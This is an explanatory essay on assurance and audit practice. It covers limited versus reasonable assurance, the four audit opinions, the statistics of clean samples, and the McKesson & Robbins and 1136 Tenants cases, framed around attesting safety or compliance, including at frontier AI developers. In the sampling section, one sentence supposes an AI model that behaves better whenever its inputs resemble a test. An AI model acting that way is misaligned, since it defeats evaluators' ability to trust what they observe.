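# Limited-Scope Assurance and Full Audit as Grounds for Attesting Safety or Compliance

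## What an assurance report claims and what work supports it

In assurance work, an independent examiner checks a claim so that other people can rely on it. The best-known kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. Examiners also give assurance on sustainability reports, compliance with laws, the handling of personal data and, in 2026, the conduct of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

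The examiner, called the practitioner, may do little more than hold interviews and run a few tests, or may investigate thoroughly enough to state a positive opinion. The organisation often then wants a public attestation, which is a signed statement that it is safe or that it complies with its rules. The practitioner may sign this statement, or the organisation may sign it and cite the practitioner's work. Whether the lighter work can support such a statement depends on what the practitioner examined, against which standard, how closely, and how they worded the report.

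Most of the vocabulary comes from accountancy. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets global standards for each kind of work the profession does. Its International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) govern audits of financial statements. The *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2013), or ISAE 3000, covers assurance on most other subjects. The *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), or ISRS 4400, governs work in which the practitioner runs tests but offers no conclusion.

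A report cited in FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard* found that 99% of the world's largest audit firms used ISAE 3000 or a national equivalent in 2021. A newer standard will replace it for sustainability reports. IAASB (2026) has made narrow changes to ISAE 3000's rules on using outside experts, for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### Parties, subject, criteria and evidence

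An assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the subject, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users use the result to help them make decisions. For example, a chemical company's rules might require an engineer to test every pressure-relief valve once a year. The company is the responsible party, and the users might be a regulator, an insurer and the people who live next to the plant. The IAASB lets the company be one of the users, but not the only one. The practitioner cannot be the responsible party, a user or the party that commissions the work. The responsible party can commission the work, and in many engagements it does.

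The subject of an assurance report includes both the thing itself, here the testing of valves during a given year, and what somebody asserts about it, here the company's statement that it tested every valve on time. Accountants call the work an attestation engagement if the company makes the statement and the practitioner checks it, and a direct engagement if the practitioner does the measuring and reports the result. In an attestation engagement, the company needs its own reasonable basis for the statement and cannot rely on the practitioner's later check instead.

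Criteria are the standard against which the practitioner judges the subject. In the example, they are the yearly-test rule and the definitions it needs: which valves count, what a test involves, and how many days overdue a test must be to count as late. Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant to the users' decisions and complete enough to omit nothing that could reasonably change those decisions. They must be reliable enough for different practitioners to reach similar results. They must also be unbiased, understandable and available to users. A company may write its own criteria, but the IAASB treats these as unsuitable if the resulting report would mislead its users. It also considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the users helped choose the criteria.

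The practitioner needs enough evidence of good quality, and more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, fifty reassurances from the maintenance manager may be worth less than one test that the practitioner watched. As a rough guide with exceptions, the IAASB treats outside sources as more reliable than internal ones, direct observation as more reliable than inference from enquiry, and documents made at the time as more reliable than later recollection.

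A management representation, a statement by the examined organisation that the practitioner uses as evidence, ranks low on that scale. The practitioner must still request a written one stating that the organisation has handed over everything relevant it knows of. The practitioner must also compare it with the other evidence and consider whether the people who signed it were in a position to know.

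### From agreed-upon procedures to reasonable assurance

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner and the client agree on the tests in advance. The practitioner performs them and reports each test with its result, and readers draw their own conclusions. In an IAASB example about purchasing, the practitioner asks management for a list of the year's contracts and identifies the 37, out of 125, worth more than $25,000. For each one, the practitioner checks whether at least three approved contractors bid and whether the final payment matched the contract.

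In one version of the specimen report, all 37 contracts pass. In another, one contract for $65,000 was awarded without bidding, and 26 of the 37 payments differed from the contract price. Management attributes the missing bids to an emergency and the payment differences to a 1% rise in sales tax. The practitioner records both explanations as management's and expresses no view on whether they are true.

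The practitioner may not add that the company's purchasing is sound, even if the findings are good. The report must state that the work is not an assurance engagement, that the practitioner makes no representation about whether the tests were the right ones, and that more tests might have brought other matters to light. The IAASB warns against phrases such as "we certify" and "we verify", which imply a conclusion that nobody reached. The international ethics code for accountants does not require independence for this work, although a national law or a contract may. A practitioner who knows of facts that make the tests inappropriate for their purpose must turn the job down. The IAASB's first example is that the tests were selected to bias the readers' decisions.

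Limited assurance ends in a conclusion. The practitioner learns enough about the subject to identify where a material misstatement is likely, then designs tests for those areas. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to change the decisions of people who rely on the report. The tests rely mainly on enquiry and analysis of figures, as in the accountants' review engagement, the standard form of limited assurance on financial statements. Compared with an auditor, the practitioner may examine fewer items, use quarterly totals rather than monthly ones, and resolve an unusual fluctuation by asking about it. For the valves, the practitioner might interview maintenance staff, compare the number of tests in each quarter with the number of valves, and check some certificates.

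Limited assurance also imposes a duty that agreed-upon procedures do not. If the practitioner comes to believe that the company's statement may be materially wrong, they must keep investigating until they confirm or rule out the suspicion.

A limited assurance conclusion usually says that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company broke the rule in any material respect. Strictly, this describes only what the practitioner noticed. A practitioner who had looked at very little could write it truthfully, so the reader needs to know how much work the practitioner did. The IAASB therefore requires the report to summarize the work, ordinarily in more detail than a reasonable assurance report would. The report must also state plainly that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance would have been.

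Limited assurance is lower than reasonable assurance, but by no fixed amount. The IAASB requires only a "meaningful" level, one likely to raise users' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount, and allows anything from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance. It does not ordinarily expect anyone to quantify the level. Two limited assurance reports with identical conclusions may therefore rest on very different amounts of work.

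The IAASB, however, ties the minimum level of assurance to the stakes. The worse the consequences of a wrong conclusion, the more assurance users need for it to be meaningful to them, and in some cases only reasonable assurance is enough. A practitioner who does not expect to reach a meaningful level should not accept a limited assurance engagement. These accountants' rules seriously restrict the use of limited assurance for statements about safety, where a wrong conclusion could lead to deaths.

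Reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, ends in a positive opinion. One of the IAASB's specimens reads, "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". To give this opinion, the practitioner must assess the risks of material misstatement, not just identify where misstatements are likely. The practitioner must also study the company's controls over its own statement and confirm, by more than asking, that they exist. If the practitioner intends to rely on those controls, or if no other test would produce enough evidence, the practitioner must also test whether they worked in practice.

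At the chemical plant, the practitioner might check the valve register against engineering drawings and what they see on a walk around the site, and test the software that schedules the work. They might then draw a sample of valves and trace each one to a certificate and to the testing engineer's log. Auditors of financial statements also work at this level. Practitioners still can't be certain of their conclusions, because they test selectively, controls can fail, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

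| | Agreed-upon procedures | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the tests | Practitioner and client together | Practitioner | Practitioner |
| Typical work | The agreed tests and no others | Enquiry, analysis and some inspection, aimed at likely trouble spots | Risk assessment, study of controls, detailed tests |
| Form of the result | A finding for each test | "Nothing has come to our attention…" | "In our opinion…" |
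| Who draws the conclusion | The reader | The practitioner | The practitioner |

The IAASB does not allow a practitioner in a reasonable assurance engagement to issue a limited assurance report instead just because evidence is lacking. A change in the client's needs or a genuine misunderstanding about the engagement can justify a switch between levels.

### Two meanings of "limited"

The word "limited" in "limited assurance" means that the practitioner has done less work and is less confident. In ordinary speech, a limited examination can also be one that covers only part of the subject. A report can be limited in either way without being limited in the other.

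A practitioner might examine and test the relief valves in a single building thoroughly enough to give a positive opinion, or interview managers about every safety rule at every plant the company owns and report that nothing came to light. ISAE 3000 permits both the narrow, deep report and the wide, shallow one. A practitioner may take on one part of a larger subject, and may give separate conclusions on separate parts, at different levels of assurance, in the same report.

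Readers can misread the two kinds of report in different ways. They may take a narrow report to cover more than it does. For example, the company announces that independent experts have confirmed its valve testing, and few people notice that the experts saw only one building out of twelve. The IAASB suggests that the practitioner consider beforehand how the company will present and distribute the result, and whether it is leaving out more significant activities with worse outcomes. The report may also need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject. With a wide report, readers see the whole company named in the conclusion and mistake its weak wording for strong wording. A seal or logo can cause either mistake, so the IAASB forbids practitioners to report by symbol unless a written report is readily available alongside it.

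A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period that the practitioner examined, not whether the process will keep working afterwards. For example, an assurance report can support the claim that a company tested its valves last year, but not the open-ended claim that it tests its valves.

A full audit is an engagement at reasonable assurance that examines everything the resulting attestation covers. Limited-scope assurance examines less, tests less deeply, or both. The same work can therefore be a full audit of one claim and limited-scope assurance for another. For example, a deep examination of the valves in one building is a full audit if the company attests to those valves, but limited-scope assurance if it attests to its valves in general.

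### The four opinions

Practitioners do not always reach the conclusion their client hoped for, and the profession has standard forms for the cases where they don't. The rules for audits of accounts are in the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, and the qualified report at their centre has a history that runs through frauds such as the one at McKesson & Robbins in 1938. An unmodified opinion, which many people call a clean one, states that the accounts meet the criteria in all material respects. The other three are modified opinions:

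- A qualified opinion states that the accounts meet the criteria except for a particular matter.
- An adverse opinion states that the accounts as a whole do not meet the criteria.
- A disclaimer of opinion states that the auditor could not obtain enough evidence to give an opinion.

The choice among them depends first on whether the auditor has found a material misstatement or could not get the evidence to tell whether there is one. The second situation, called a scope limitation, can result from an accident such as a fire in the archive, from the timing of the work, or from the client's refusal to open its records.

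The auditor then asks whether a material problem is also pervasive. A problem is pervasive if its effects, or possible effects, reach beyond particular items in the accounts, if the items it affects make up, or could make up, a substantial proportion of the whole, or if it concerns disclosures that are fundamental to understanding the accounts.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
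|---|---|---|
| The auditor has found a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

The test is still current, since the Irish regulator's new edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), has the same table and applies to accounting periods that start on or after 15 December 2026. ISAE 3000 contains the same set of outcomes for subjects other than accounts, where they are called conclusions, so the valves can again serve as an example.

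Suppose the company claims to have tested all its valves, and the practitioner finds that it skipped those in one small warehouse. The practitioner gives a qualified conclusion that the claim holds except for the warehouse. If the company skipped a third of its valves across every site, the conclusion is adverse. If a flood destroyed the warehouse's records and no other evidence can show whether its valves were tested, the conclusion is again qualified, but for the *possible* effects of the missing evidence. If the company will not let the practitioner see its test records at any site, the practitioner disclaims a conclusion. The practitioner gives an adverse conclusion when they know the claim is false, and a disclaimer when they cannot tell whether it is true.

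If management restricts access to evidence after an auditor has accepted the job, the auditor must ask management to lift the restriction, then take the matter to the board or its equivalent, and look for another way to get the same evidence. If all of that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the IAASB requires the auditor to withdraw where the law and circumstances allow, and otherwise to disclaim an opinion. ISAE 3000 is stricter about a restriction that a client writes into the terms from the start. A practitioner who believes the restriction will lead to a disclaimer may not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless a law requires it.

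A client cannot use a scope limitation to hide other problems, because an auditor who disclaims an opinion must still describe any other problem that would have required a modified opinion. An auditor who issues an adverse opinion or a disclaimer also may not give a clean opinion on one part of the accounts in the same report, which the IAASB believes would contradict the opinion on the whole.

The four opinions report what the practitioner concluded and are easy to confuse with the levels of assurance, which describe how much work the practitioner set out to do. Either a limited or a reasonable assurance report can be clean, qualified or adverse. A qualified audit opinion may rest on far more evidence than a clean limited assurance report, which uses the wording "nothing has come to our attention".

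### Compliance and safety

Suppose the practitioner gives a clean opinion, at reasonable assurance, that the company tested every relief valve on time. The company has followed its rule, but the plant may still be unsafe. For example, the company may have doubled the size of its main reactor and kept the old valve. That valve could open at the right pressure in every annual test and still be too small to prevent an explosion.

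Compliance means that the company followed the rule, which makes the neighbours safe only if following it keeps the risk of harm acceptably low. Showing that it does takes evidence from engineering, experiments and accident records, which the test certificates don't provide. A practitioner engaged to report on compliance doesn't need to collect this evidence and usually won't have it. A company can also break a badly drafted rule without endangering anyone.

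A practitioner could in principle report on safety directly, but would need criteria for it. ISAE 3000 requires that the subject be capable of consistent measurement against the criteria, and the IAASB rejects vague descriptions of expectations. "The plant is safe" is too vague. "Every relief valve can discharge the maximum flow calculated for its vessel" might be acceptable, and a practitioner with the right engineers on the team could test it. The practitioner could then attest only to that claim, and whether it amounts to safety would remain open to argument.

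Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, even though the conclusion is more modest. The same holds for the subject being assessed. Doing less work lowers the practitioner's confidence in the answer, but it does not make a vague question clearer.

The difficulty is worse when the company writes the rule it is assessed against. A company whose safety policy promises little can easily get a clean opinion, while a company with a stricter policy may miss one of its own targets and get a qualified one. Readers who compare the opinions without reading the policies will wrongly rank the first company higher.

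### What a clean spot test shows

Practitioners at every level of assurance examine samples and often find nothing wrong. If they chose the sample at random, a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

Let p be the share of the company's valves that nobody tested. A valve drawn at random turns out to be in order with probability 1 − p, and n such draws all turn out to be in order with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

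p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For samples of about 30 items or more, 3/n is a good approximation, but for very small samples it is well above the true bound. The last column below applies the bound to a company with 4,000 valves.

| Random items checked, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Untested valves this could leave, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 450 |
| 59 | 5.0% | about 200 |
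| 299 | 1.0% | about 40 |

(The formula assumes that the sample is small beside the whole. If the practitioner checks a large share of all the items, the true bound is somewhat lower.)

A sample of 25 valves with no failures is still compatible with more than one valve in ten going untested. If the true failure rate is 5%, a sample of that size will show no failures 28% of the time, and if the rate is 2%, it will show none 60% of the time. Supporting an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate takes 59 items if none fail and 93 if one does.

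Ruling out rare and severe harms requires very large samples. To bound a failure rate at one in 10,000, the practitioner must test about 30,000 items and find no failures. The calculation also counts every valve equally, although the one on the main reactor matters more than one on a water tank. A sensible practitioner will therefore examine the critical items separately, all of them if possible, and use random sampling for the rest.

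The formula applies only if the items are chosen at random. If the company chooses them and knows which valves it tested, it can hand over 25 of those, and all 25 will pass whether it tested nearly all of its valves or only half. The practitioner has learned that at least 25 valves were in order but has no bound on the rest. This can happen even if the company is honest, because a manager who offers the files that are easiest to find will tend to offer those from the best-run site.

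An incomplete list can also make a sample understate the possible failures, and this error is harder to see. Suppose the register holds 3,600 of the 4,000 valves, and the other 400 are missing because nobody ever scheduled them for testing. The practitioner draws 59 valves from the register at random, and all are in order. That bounds the failures among the listed valves at about 5%, or 180. But the 400 unlisted valves could not have been drawn, and all of them might be faulty. The total could therefore reach 580, or 14.5% of all the valves, nearly three times the 5% that the practitioner would have calculated.

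The specimen report in ISRS 4400 clearly has the same weakness. Its tests start from management's own list of 125 contracts and cover all 37 above $25,000, so there is no sampling error for that group. The tests provide no information about the 88 smaller contracts or any that management left off the list.

Finally, the items may behave differently when observed. If the practitioner watches the maintenance crew perform 59 tests, the crew will probably follow the manual all 59 times. The bound then applies only to tests with an observer present and does not limit the failure rate on an ordinary night shift. The same problem would arise with an AI model that behaved better whenever its inputs resembled a test.

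Testing more items does not fix any of these faults, because in each case the sample differs from what the report is about. The practitioner has to draw the sample personally, build the list of items to sample from a source the company had no reason to trim, such as purchase records or engineering drawings, and prefer unannounced visits or records that staff made before they knew an examiner was coming. These steps require access and time, which a lighter engagement cuts first.

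## McKesson and Robbins and the history of the qualified audit report

The audit opinions in use today took about a century to develop. In the 1890s an auditor with doubts could hide them in a vague phrase, and in the 1940s an American accountant could still put his name to accounts without giving any opinion on them. Much of the change in the United States followed a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, whose auditors had performed nearly all the procedures their profession then required.

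### What auditors certified before 1938

Two decisions of the English Court of Appeal set out what an auditor owed to shareholders. The first concerned the London and General Bank, which had lent much of its money to a few connected borrowers on poor security. Early in 1892 its auditor warned the directors about these loans in a private report and advised them to pay no dividend. The chairman persuaded him to remove that advice. The auditor told the shareholders only that the value of the assets was "dependent upon realisation", which is true of almost any asset. The bank paid the dividend and collapsed the same year.

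In 1895 the court held the auditor liable for that dividend. Lord Justice Lindley accepted that an auditor does not insure anyone against loss, but said he must not certify what he does not believe to be true and must take reasonable care before he believes it. He added that the auditor had not done his duty by giving shareholders just enough information to make them ask for more.

In the second case, decided in 1896, the court instead cleared the auditors. For years the manager of the Kingston Cotton Mill had overstated its stock of cotton and yarn, which made the company look profitable. The auditors took the figures from his signed certificate, and this was stated on the balance sheet. They could have caught him by adding each year's purchases to the opening stock and subtracting what the mill had sold. The court held, however, that an auditor, whom Lord Justice Lopes called "a watch-dog,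 but not a bloodhound", need not take stock and may trust an apparently honest official if nothing arouses suspicion.

In a balance-sheet audit, American auditors of the 1930s checked the year-end figures against samples of the company's books and papers, and relied on its internal controls to catch most errors. According to the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), the standard certificate of 1934 stated that the auditors had obtained explanations from the company's officers and employees, and that they had not made a detailed audit of the transactions.

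### A drug business that did not exist

The president of McKesson & Robbins, known as F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. Three of his brothers helped him, all under false names. One was the company's assistant treasurer, another ran its shipping and warehousing at Bridgeport, Connecticut, and the third managed a set of dummy firms from outside the company.

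The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities markets, held hearings on the case in 1939. Its findings, summarized in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), show how the scheme worked in its final form, from the middle of 1935:

1. McKesson "bought" crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who supposedly kept the goods in their own warehouses.
2. A sales agent, W. W. Smith & Company, "sold" the drugs to foreign customers and had the suppliers ship them directly.
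3. A Montreal bank, Manning & Company, "paid" the suppliers and "collected" from the customers on McKesson's behalf.

The suppliers, the agent and the bank were inventions or fronts. The foreign customers were real firms, but they had done no such business with McKesson. Coster's group produced invoices, shipping notices and bank statements on printed forms, and the company's ordinary bookkeepers entered them alongside its genuine trade.

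In earlier years the group had used real money, so the books recorded actual movements of cash and the trade was harder to doubt. About $24.8 million left the McKesson companies in connection with the false transactions, and all but $2.9 million came back as supposed payments from customers or transfers from Manning.

McKesson and Robbins's accounts for 1937 showed assets of more than $87 million. About $19 million of this did not exist: $10 million of inventory, $9 million of customers' debts and $75,000 in the bank. The false assets were more than a fifth of the total, and the false debts were about a third of what customers appeared to owe. The accounts also included $18.2 million of invented sales.

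The crude drug department reported a profit every year, but TIME's *trade drug mystery* describes how, on the books, the profit went back into inventory and money owed by customers. The company's treasurer investigated, and in December 1938 the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in the company's shares. Coster shot himself on 16 December.

### What Price Waterhouse tested

Price Waterhouse had audited Coster's businesses for 14 years. Its 1937 audit took 21,000 hours, according to a confidential letter that the American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body, sent to its members during the hearings. The auditors made many checks on the crude drugs, but almost all their evidence came from the people running the fraud.

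| Claim in the accounts | What the auditors checked | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| The suppliers held McKesson's drugs | Stock records, and confirmations mailed to the auditors' own offices | Forged by Coster's group, or built on its forgeries |
| The drugs were worth the stated amount | Purchase invoices, later sales invoices and prices in trade journals | Forged, except for the journals |
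| Customers owed the stated amounts | Ledgers, invoices, shipping notices and later collections through Manning | Forged, or built on forgeries |
| The debts were safe | A guarantee from W. W. Smith and a credit report on its parent company | Forged or worthless |

Price Waterhouse also relied on company officials' signed certificates for the quantity and condition of the stock. The balance sheet noted this in brackets, much as the Kingston balance sheet had forty years earlier. The auditors did not inspect the drugs, even when the company supposedly stored them at Bridgeport before 1935.

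The auditors also did not write to the customers to ask what they owed. They suggested it to Coster, who asked them not to. They agreed because customers appeared to pay promptly, the accounts showed no bad debts, and W. W. Smith had guaranteed losses of up to $900,000. TIME's *ACCOUNTING* reports that when the news broke, one Price Waterhouse man exclaimed that crude drugs was "the best-run department in the business".

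The profession's customs allowed all of this. Auditors wrote to customers only if the client agreed or if they thought it necessary. They disagreed about how to verify stock. Many thought they should check only the records, while others of equal authority wanted auditors to count some of the stock or watch the company count it. Both steps cost the client money, and auditors did not consider themselves experts in the value of drugs or cotton.

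The SEC found that the auditors spent about 97% of their time on the company's other units, mostly wholesale houses, which held about 70% of the reported assets. They spent about 3% of their time on the remaining 30% of the assets, which included every fictitious item. Based on the Institute's figure for total hours, that was roughly 630 hours.

### The SEC's findings and the rules of 1939

The SEC concluded that Price Waterhouse had substantially followed the audit procedures that the profession considered mandatory, but had missed the fraud because it carried them out with too little vigilance and curiosity. The SEC also believed that inspecting the inventory and writing to customers should have exposed the fraud.

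Price Waterhouse argued that nobody could expect an audit to detect a conspiracy led by the company's president, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of much more work. Others concluded that only checking every transaction would have been enough. The SEC rejected both arguments. It considered detecting gross overstatements a major purpose of an audit, whoever had caused them, and pointed out that a complete check by the same staff would only have covered more of the same forged papers. I find this the most useful part of its report because it separates the amount of testing from the independence of the evidence. Randomly sampling forged invoices can bound the share of invoices that are missing, but it can't show whether the drugs exist.

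Before the SEC had finished its investigation, the Institute's council adopted two new procedures in May 1939, and its members approved a modified version in September. Auditors were to attend the stock-taking if stock was a material factor in the accounts, and satisfy themselves that the company's methods worked. They were also to confirm customers' debts directly with the customers if those debts were a significant part of the assets. Both duties applied "wherever practicable and reasonable".

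Written confirmation from an outside warehouse was normally enough to verify goods stored there. But McKesson's auditors had received such letters, all of them forged, so the Institute required further inquiries if the goods made up a significant part of the company's assets. TIME reported that the whiskey maker Schenley wanted more than its accountants could offer and hired consulting engineers to establish that its $44 million inventory was there.

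The May version of the new rules also told auditors to disclose in their reports any omission of the new procedures. By September the Institute had decided that such disclosures unfairly cast doubt on sound accounts. An auditor who found a procedure impracticable and had satisfied himself by other means no longer had to mention the omission. If he had skipped a practicable procedure, he had to state a clear exception.

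The SEC preferred more disclosure, and from March 1941 its rules required auditors to name any normal procedure they had omitted for a significant item and explain why. They also had to say whether the audit met generally accepted standards, and to identify every exception and, where practicable, its effect on the accounts. The SEC had found that auditors often began their opinions with "subject to the foregoing". Readers then had to guess which of the preceding remarks were descriptions and which were reservations, a problem much like the one the London and General shareholders had faced.

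### An opinion or a disclaimer

An exception can be so large that little remains of the opinion. In December 1939 the Institute's auditing committee considered a company that wanted its auditors to examine only the head office and rely on the company's internal auditors for the branches. The branches made about 90% of the sales. Based on the committee's proportions, the branches also held inventory and receivables worth about 22% of total assets, close to the share of McKesson's assets that had been fictitious.

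The accountants asked whether they could give a qualified opinion that disclosed these limits. The committee said no. It had no reason to doubt the company, which it understood to be well managed, but it held that with so much unexamined, the auditors should give no opinion at all. It added that the auditor must decide how much to examine and cannot share this responsibility with the client.

The rules of 1939, however, let an accountant who could not give an opinion leave it out. Some accountants issued accounts on their own letterhead without comment, or marked them "for management purposes only". Others described their procedures at length but gave no opinion. A banker who received such a document could not tell whether the accountant was satisfied, had found a problem or had done little checking.

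The Institute's committee proposed a remedy in December 1947, and the members adopted a revised version in November 1949. An accountant whose name appeared with a set of accounts now had to give an unqualified opinion, a qualified opinion, or an express disclaimer with reasons. If nobody had audited the accounts, a prominent warning on every page was enough.

The American Institute of Accountants made the accountant, rather than the reader, responsible for judging what omitted procedures meant for the accounts as a whole, so listing the omissions was no longer enough. Only agreed-upon procedures still leave that judgement to the reader. The profession's standards added the adverse opinion later, in the early 1960s, so that an auditor who knew the accounts were wrong could no longer merely decline to comment.

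### "Except for" and "subject to"

By then American auditors had two main ways to qualify an opinion. They wrote "except for" when they disagreed with the company's accounting or lacked evidence that should have existed, and "subject to" when the correct accounting depended on a future event. If a customer had sued the company for half its net worth, for example, no amount of audit work could show how the court would decide, so the auditor gave an opinion subject to the outcome.

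A company that described a lawsuit fully and honestly had done everything the accounting rules required, but could still receive an opinion qualified with the words "subject to". Readers might misread the phrase as a sign of bad accounting or a prediction that the company would lose. In 1978 the Cohen Commission, an independent body set up by the profession, recommended abolishing the phrase. Some users of accounts valued it as a warning, and the change took another ten years.

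In 1988 *Statement on Auditing Standards No. 58* ended "subject to" opinions in the United States. If the company had properly disclosed a major uncertainty, the auditor now gave an unqualified opinion and drew attention to the uncertainty in a separate paragraph. After that, a qualified opinion always meant that something was wrong with the accounts or missing from the evidence.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets audit standards for companies listed in the United States, keeps this distinction in *AS 3105*. An auditor who lacks evidence may qualify the opinion or disclaim one, but should ordinarily disclaim if the client imposed a significant restriction on the audit. Coster's request that the auditors not write to his customers would count as such a restriction today.

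A client's refusal of access is treated more strictly than the loss of evidence in a fire, and I think rightly, because a fire destroys good and bad records alike, while a client who refuses access may know what the auditor would find. The auditor must also word any qualification in terms of the possible errors in the accounts, rather than the restriction (for example, "except for the limit on our work"), because readers need to know which figures may be wrong.

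### Why the SEC refuses an audit with a gap

A bank that lends to a private company can read a qualified report, ask questions and decide for itself. The SEC generally will not accept such a report from a company that sells securities to the public. Its position developed partly from the rules on auditing inventory.

In January 1942 the SEC relaxed those rules so that stock-taking would not interrupt war production. Auditors who could not observe the count were to use other tests. If those tests did not satisfy them, they could in some cases write that they had "no reason to believe" that the stock figures were unfair. This wording is close to that of a limited assurance conclusion, but it appeared in the report on a full audit.

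Auditors kept using the phrase "no reason to believe" after the war. In 1948 the SEC ruled that the auditors of Drayer-Hanson had no justification for using it, because they could have carried out other effective procedures. By 1962 it had become common in first audits of private companies that were about to sell shares. In one example, the auditors had observed the stock-taking in September 1961 but not in the three preceding years, and said they had "no reason to believe" that the figures for those years were wrong.

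Those earlier figures mattered because stock feeds directly into profit:

profit before other expenses = sales − (opening stock + purchases − closing stock)

If the company had understated its inventory by $1 million in September 1960, its profit for the following year would have been $1 million too high, just before it offered shares to the public.

In 1962 the SEC said that an auditor who had satisfied himself by other means should give an unqualified opinion, and that one who had not should give no positive opinion, which would make the company's filing defective. The law required a certificate based on an audit that met generally accepted standards, and an auditor who qualifies his opinion because the scope of his audit was limited is admitting that he could not complete such an audit. This position remains in the SEC's *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins*. SEC staff also reject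 opinions qualified because the company used unacceptable accounting, since the company can correct its accounts.

Because the SEC does not accept "except for" reports, a company that withholds evidence from its auditor cannot complete its filing. The company is also usually the party best able to supply the missing evidence. If the SEC accepted such reports, a company with something to hide could choose the embarrassment of a qualification over letting the auditor look.

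Under the federal rule, as published by CustomsMobile, an auditor's opinion on a company's controls over its financial reporting must be "either unqualified or adverse", so it cannot be qualified. The auditor may disclaim an opinion only in the rare case of a scope limitation that nobody can overcome.

A pass-or-fail safety certificate cannot include an "except for" qualification. Suppose an examiner has checked eleven of a company's twelve plants but could not enter the last. A financial auditor could describe such a gap in a qualified opinion, but if the examiner certifies all twelve plants, the certificate will not show it. To keep the certificate truthful, the examiner must withhold it over any problem serious enough to qualify an audit opinion.

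Withholding a certificate can also hide how much the examiner was allowed to inspect. A company that kept the examiner out of one plant gets the same result as one that kept the examiner out of all twelve, and outsiders may never learn that either applied. The SEC saw a similar problem in 1940, when it recommended that auditors who abandon an audit still report what they had done and why they stopped, and that the company send this report to every shareholder.

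The company can also avoid a refusal by asking for a certificate that covers only the eleven plants, which the public may take to cover all twelve. Coster could not have left out his crude drugs this way, because securities law required accounts for the whole company. A certificate that allows no reservations therefore depends heavily on who sets its scope. If the company does, the certificate needs to name the plant that the examiner did not see.

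## 1136 Tenants' Corporation and the review engagement

From 1949, American accountants who gave no opinion on a set of accounts had to say so. The rules gave much less guidance on the work they owed a client who wanted accounts but no audit. A New York lawsuit over a $600 engagement exposed that gap, and in 1978 the profession filled it by defining two services more limited than an audit, including the review.

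### A $600 engagement

1136 Tenants' Corporation was a cooperative, a company whose shareholders lived in the apartment building it owned. A managing agent, Riker & Co., handled its money. Chesarek (1975), in *A Basis for Evaluating the Consequences of the 1136 Tenants Case*, recounts that the agent's head, Jerome Riker, hired the small accounting firm Max Rothenberg & Co. in August 1963 for $600 a year. Nobody wrote the agreement down. According to the New York Appellate Division's *1136 Tenants Corp. v. Max Rothenberg & Co* (1967), it consisted of conversations between Riker and one of the firm's partners.

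The firm turned Riker's monthly statements into accounts. It also sent the shareholders a yearly letter listing the mortgage interest and property tax they could deduct. Meanwhile, Riker was reporting unpaid bills as paid and keeping several clients' money in one bank account. The thefts came to light in March 1965. He had taken about $130,000 of the corporation's money and later pleaded guilty.

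The firm's accounts carried the warning "No independent verifications were undertaken thereon". The firm left this warning out of its tax letters, in which it told shareholders that the corporation had paid interest and taxes that were in fact long overdue.

The firm's own files held a worksheet headed "Missing Invoices, 1/1/63-12/31/63", which listed more than $44,000 of bills that Riker had reported as paid but for which the firm had no invoice. The firm did not pursue the matter or tell the owners.

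### What the courts decided

The corporation sued for breach of contract and negligence, saying it had hired the firm to do an audit. The firm said it had agreed only to a "write-up", which meant arranging the client's figures into accounts without checking them, and it asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial.

In 1967 three of five appellate judges held that, even if the firm had acted as "but a robot, merely doing copy work", a trial was needed to settle whether it had seen suspicious acts and owed the owners a warning. The two dissenters saw no evidence that the firm had agreed to do more than it did.

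The evidence at trial was mixed. The firm had billed for an audit and described its fee the same way in the income statement it prepared. Riker testified before the trial that he had not ordered an audit, then testified at the trial that he had. The small fee, the printed warning, and the owners' acceptance of the accounts without comment favored the firm. Justice Riccobono, who heard the case without a jury, found for the corporation and awarded it $174,066.93, about 290 times the annual fee. He added that even a write-up required some audit procedures and that the firm had a duty to detect the thefts.

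An appeals court upheld the judgment in 1971 by four votes to one, on two grounds. First, it held that the firm had agreed to audit and that its procedures were "incomplete, inadequate and improperly employed" (decision published by Leagle). One of the firm's senior partners had admitted at trial that its work went beyond a write-up. Second, the court held that the firm knew invoices were missing and had to tell the owners, whatever it had agreed to do. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, affirmed the result without an opinion in *1136 Tenants' Corp. v. Rothenberg & Co* (1972).

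The second ground is much narrower than Riccobono's duty to detect theft and easier to defend. An accountant can agree with a client to look at very little, and can clearly warn readers that nobody checked the figures. But the warning does not excuse the accountant from reporting a problem they have already noticed.

Justice Steuer, dissenting in 1971, thought it hardly credible that an embezzler would order an audit that would expose him at once. If Steuer was right about the contract, the arrangement was worse for the owners than the majority supposed, because Riker, the embezzler, had negotiated it alone and so had decided how closely the accountants would look.

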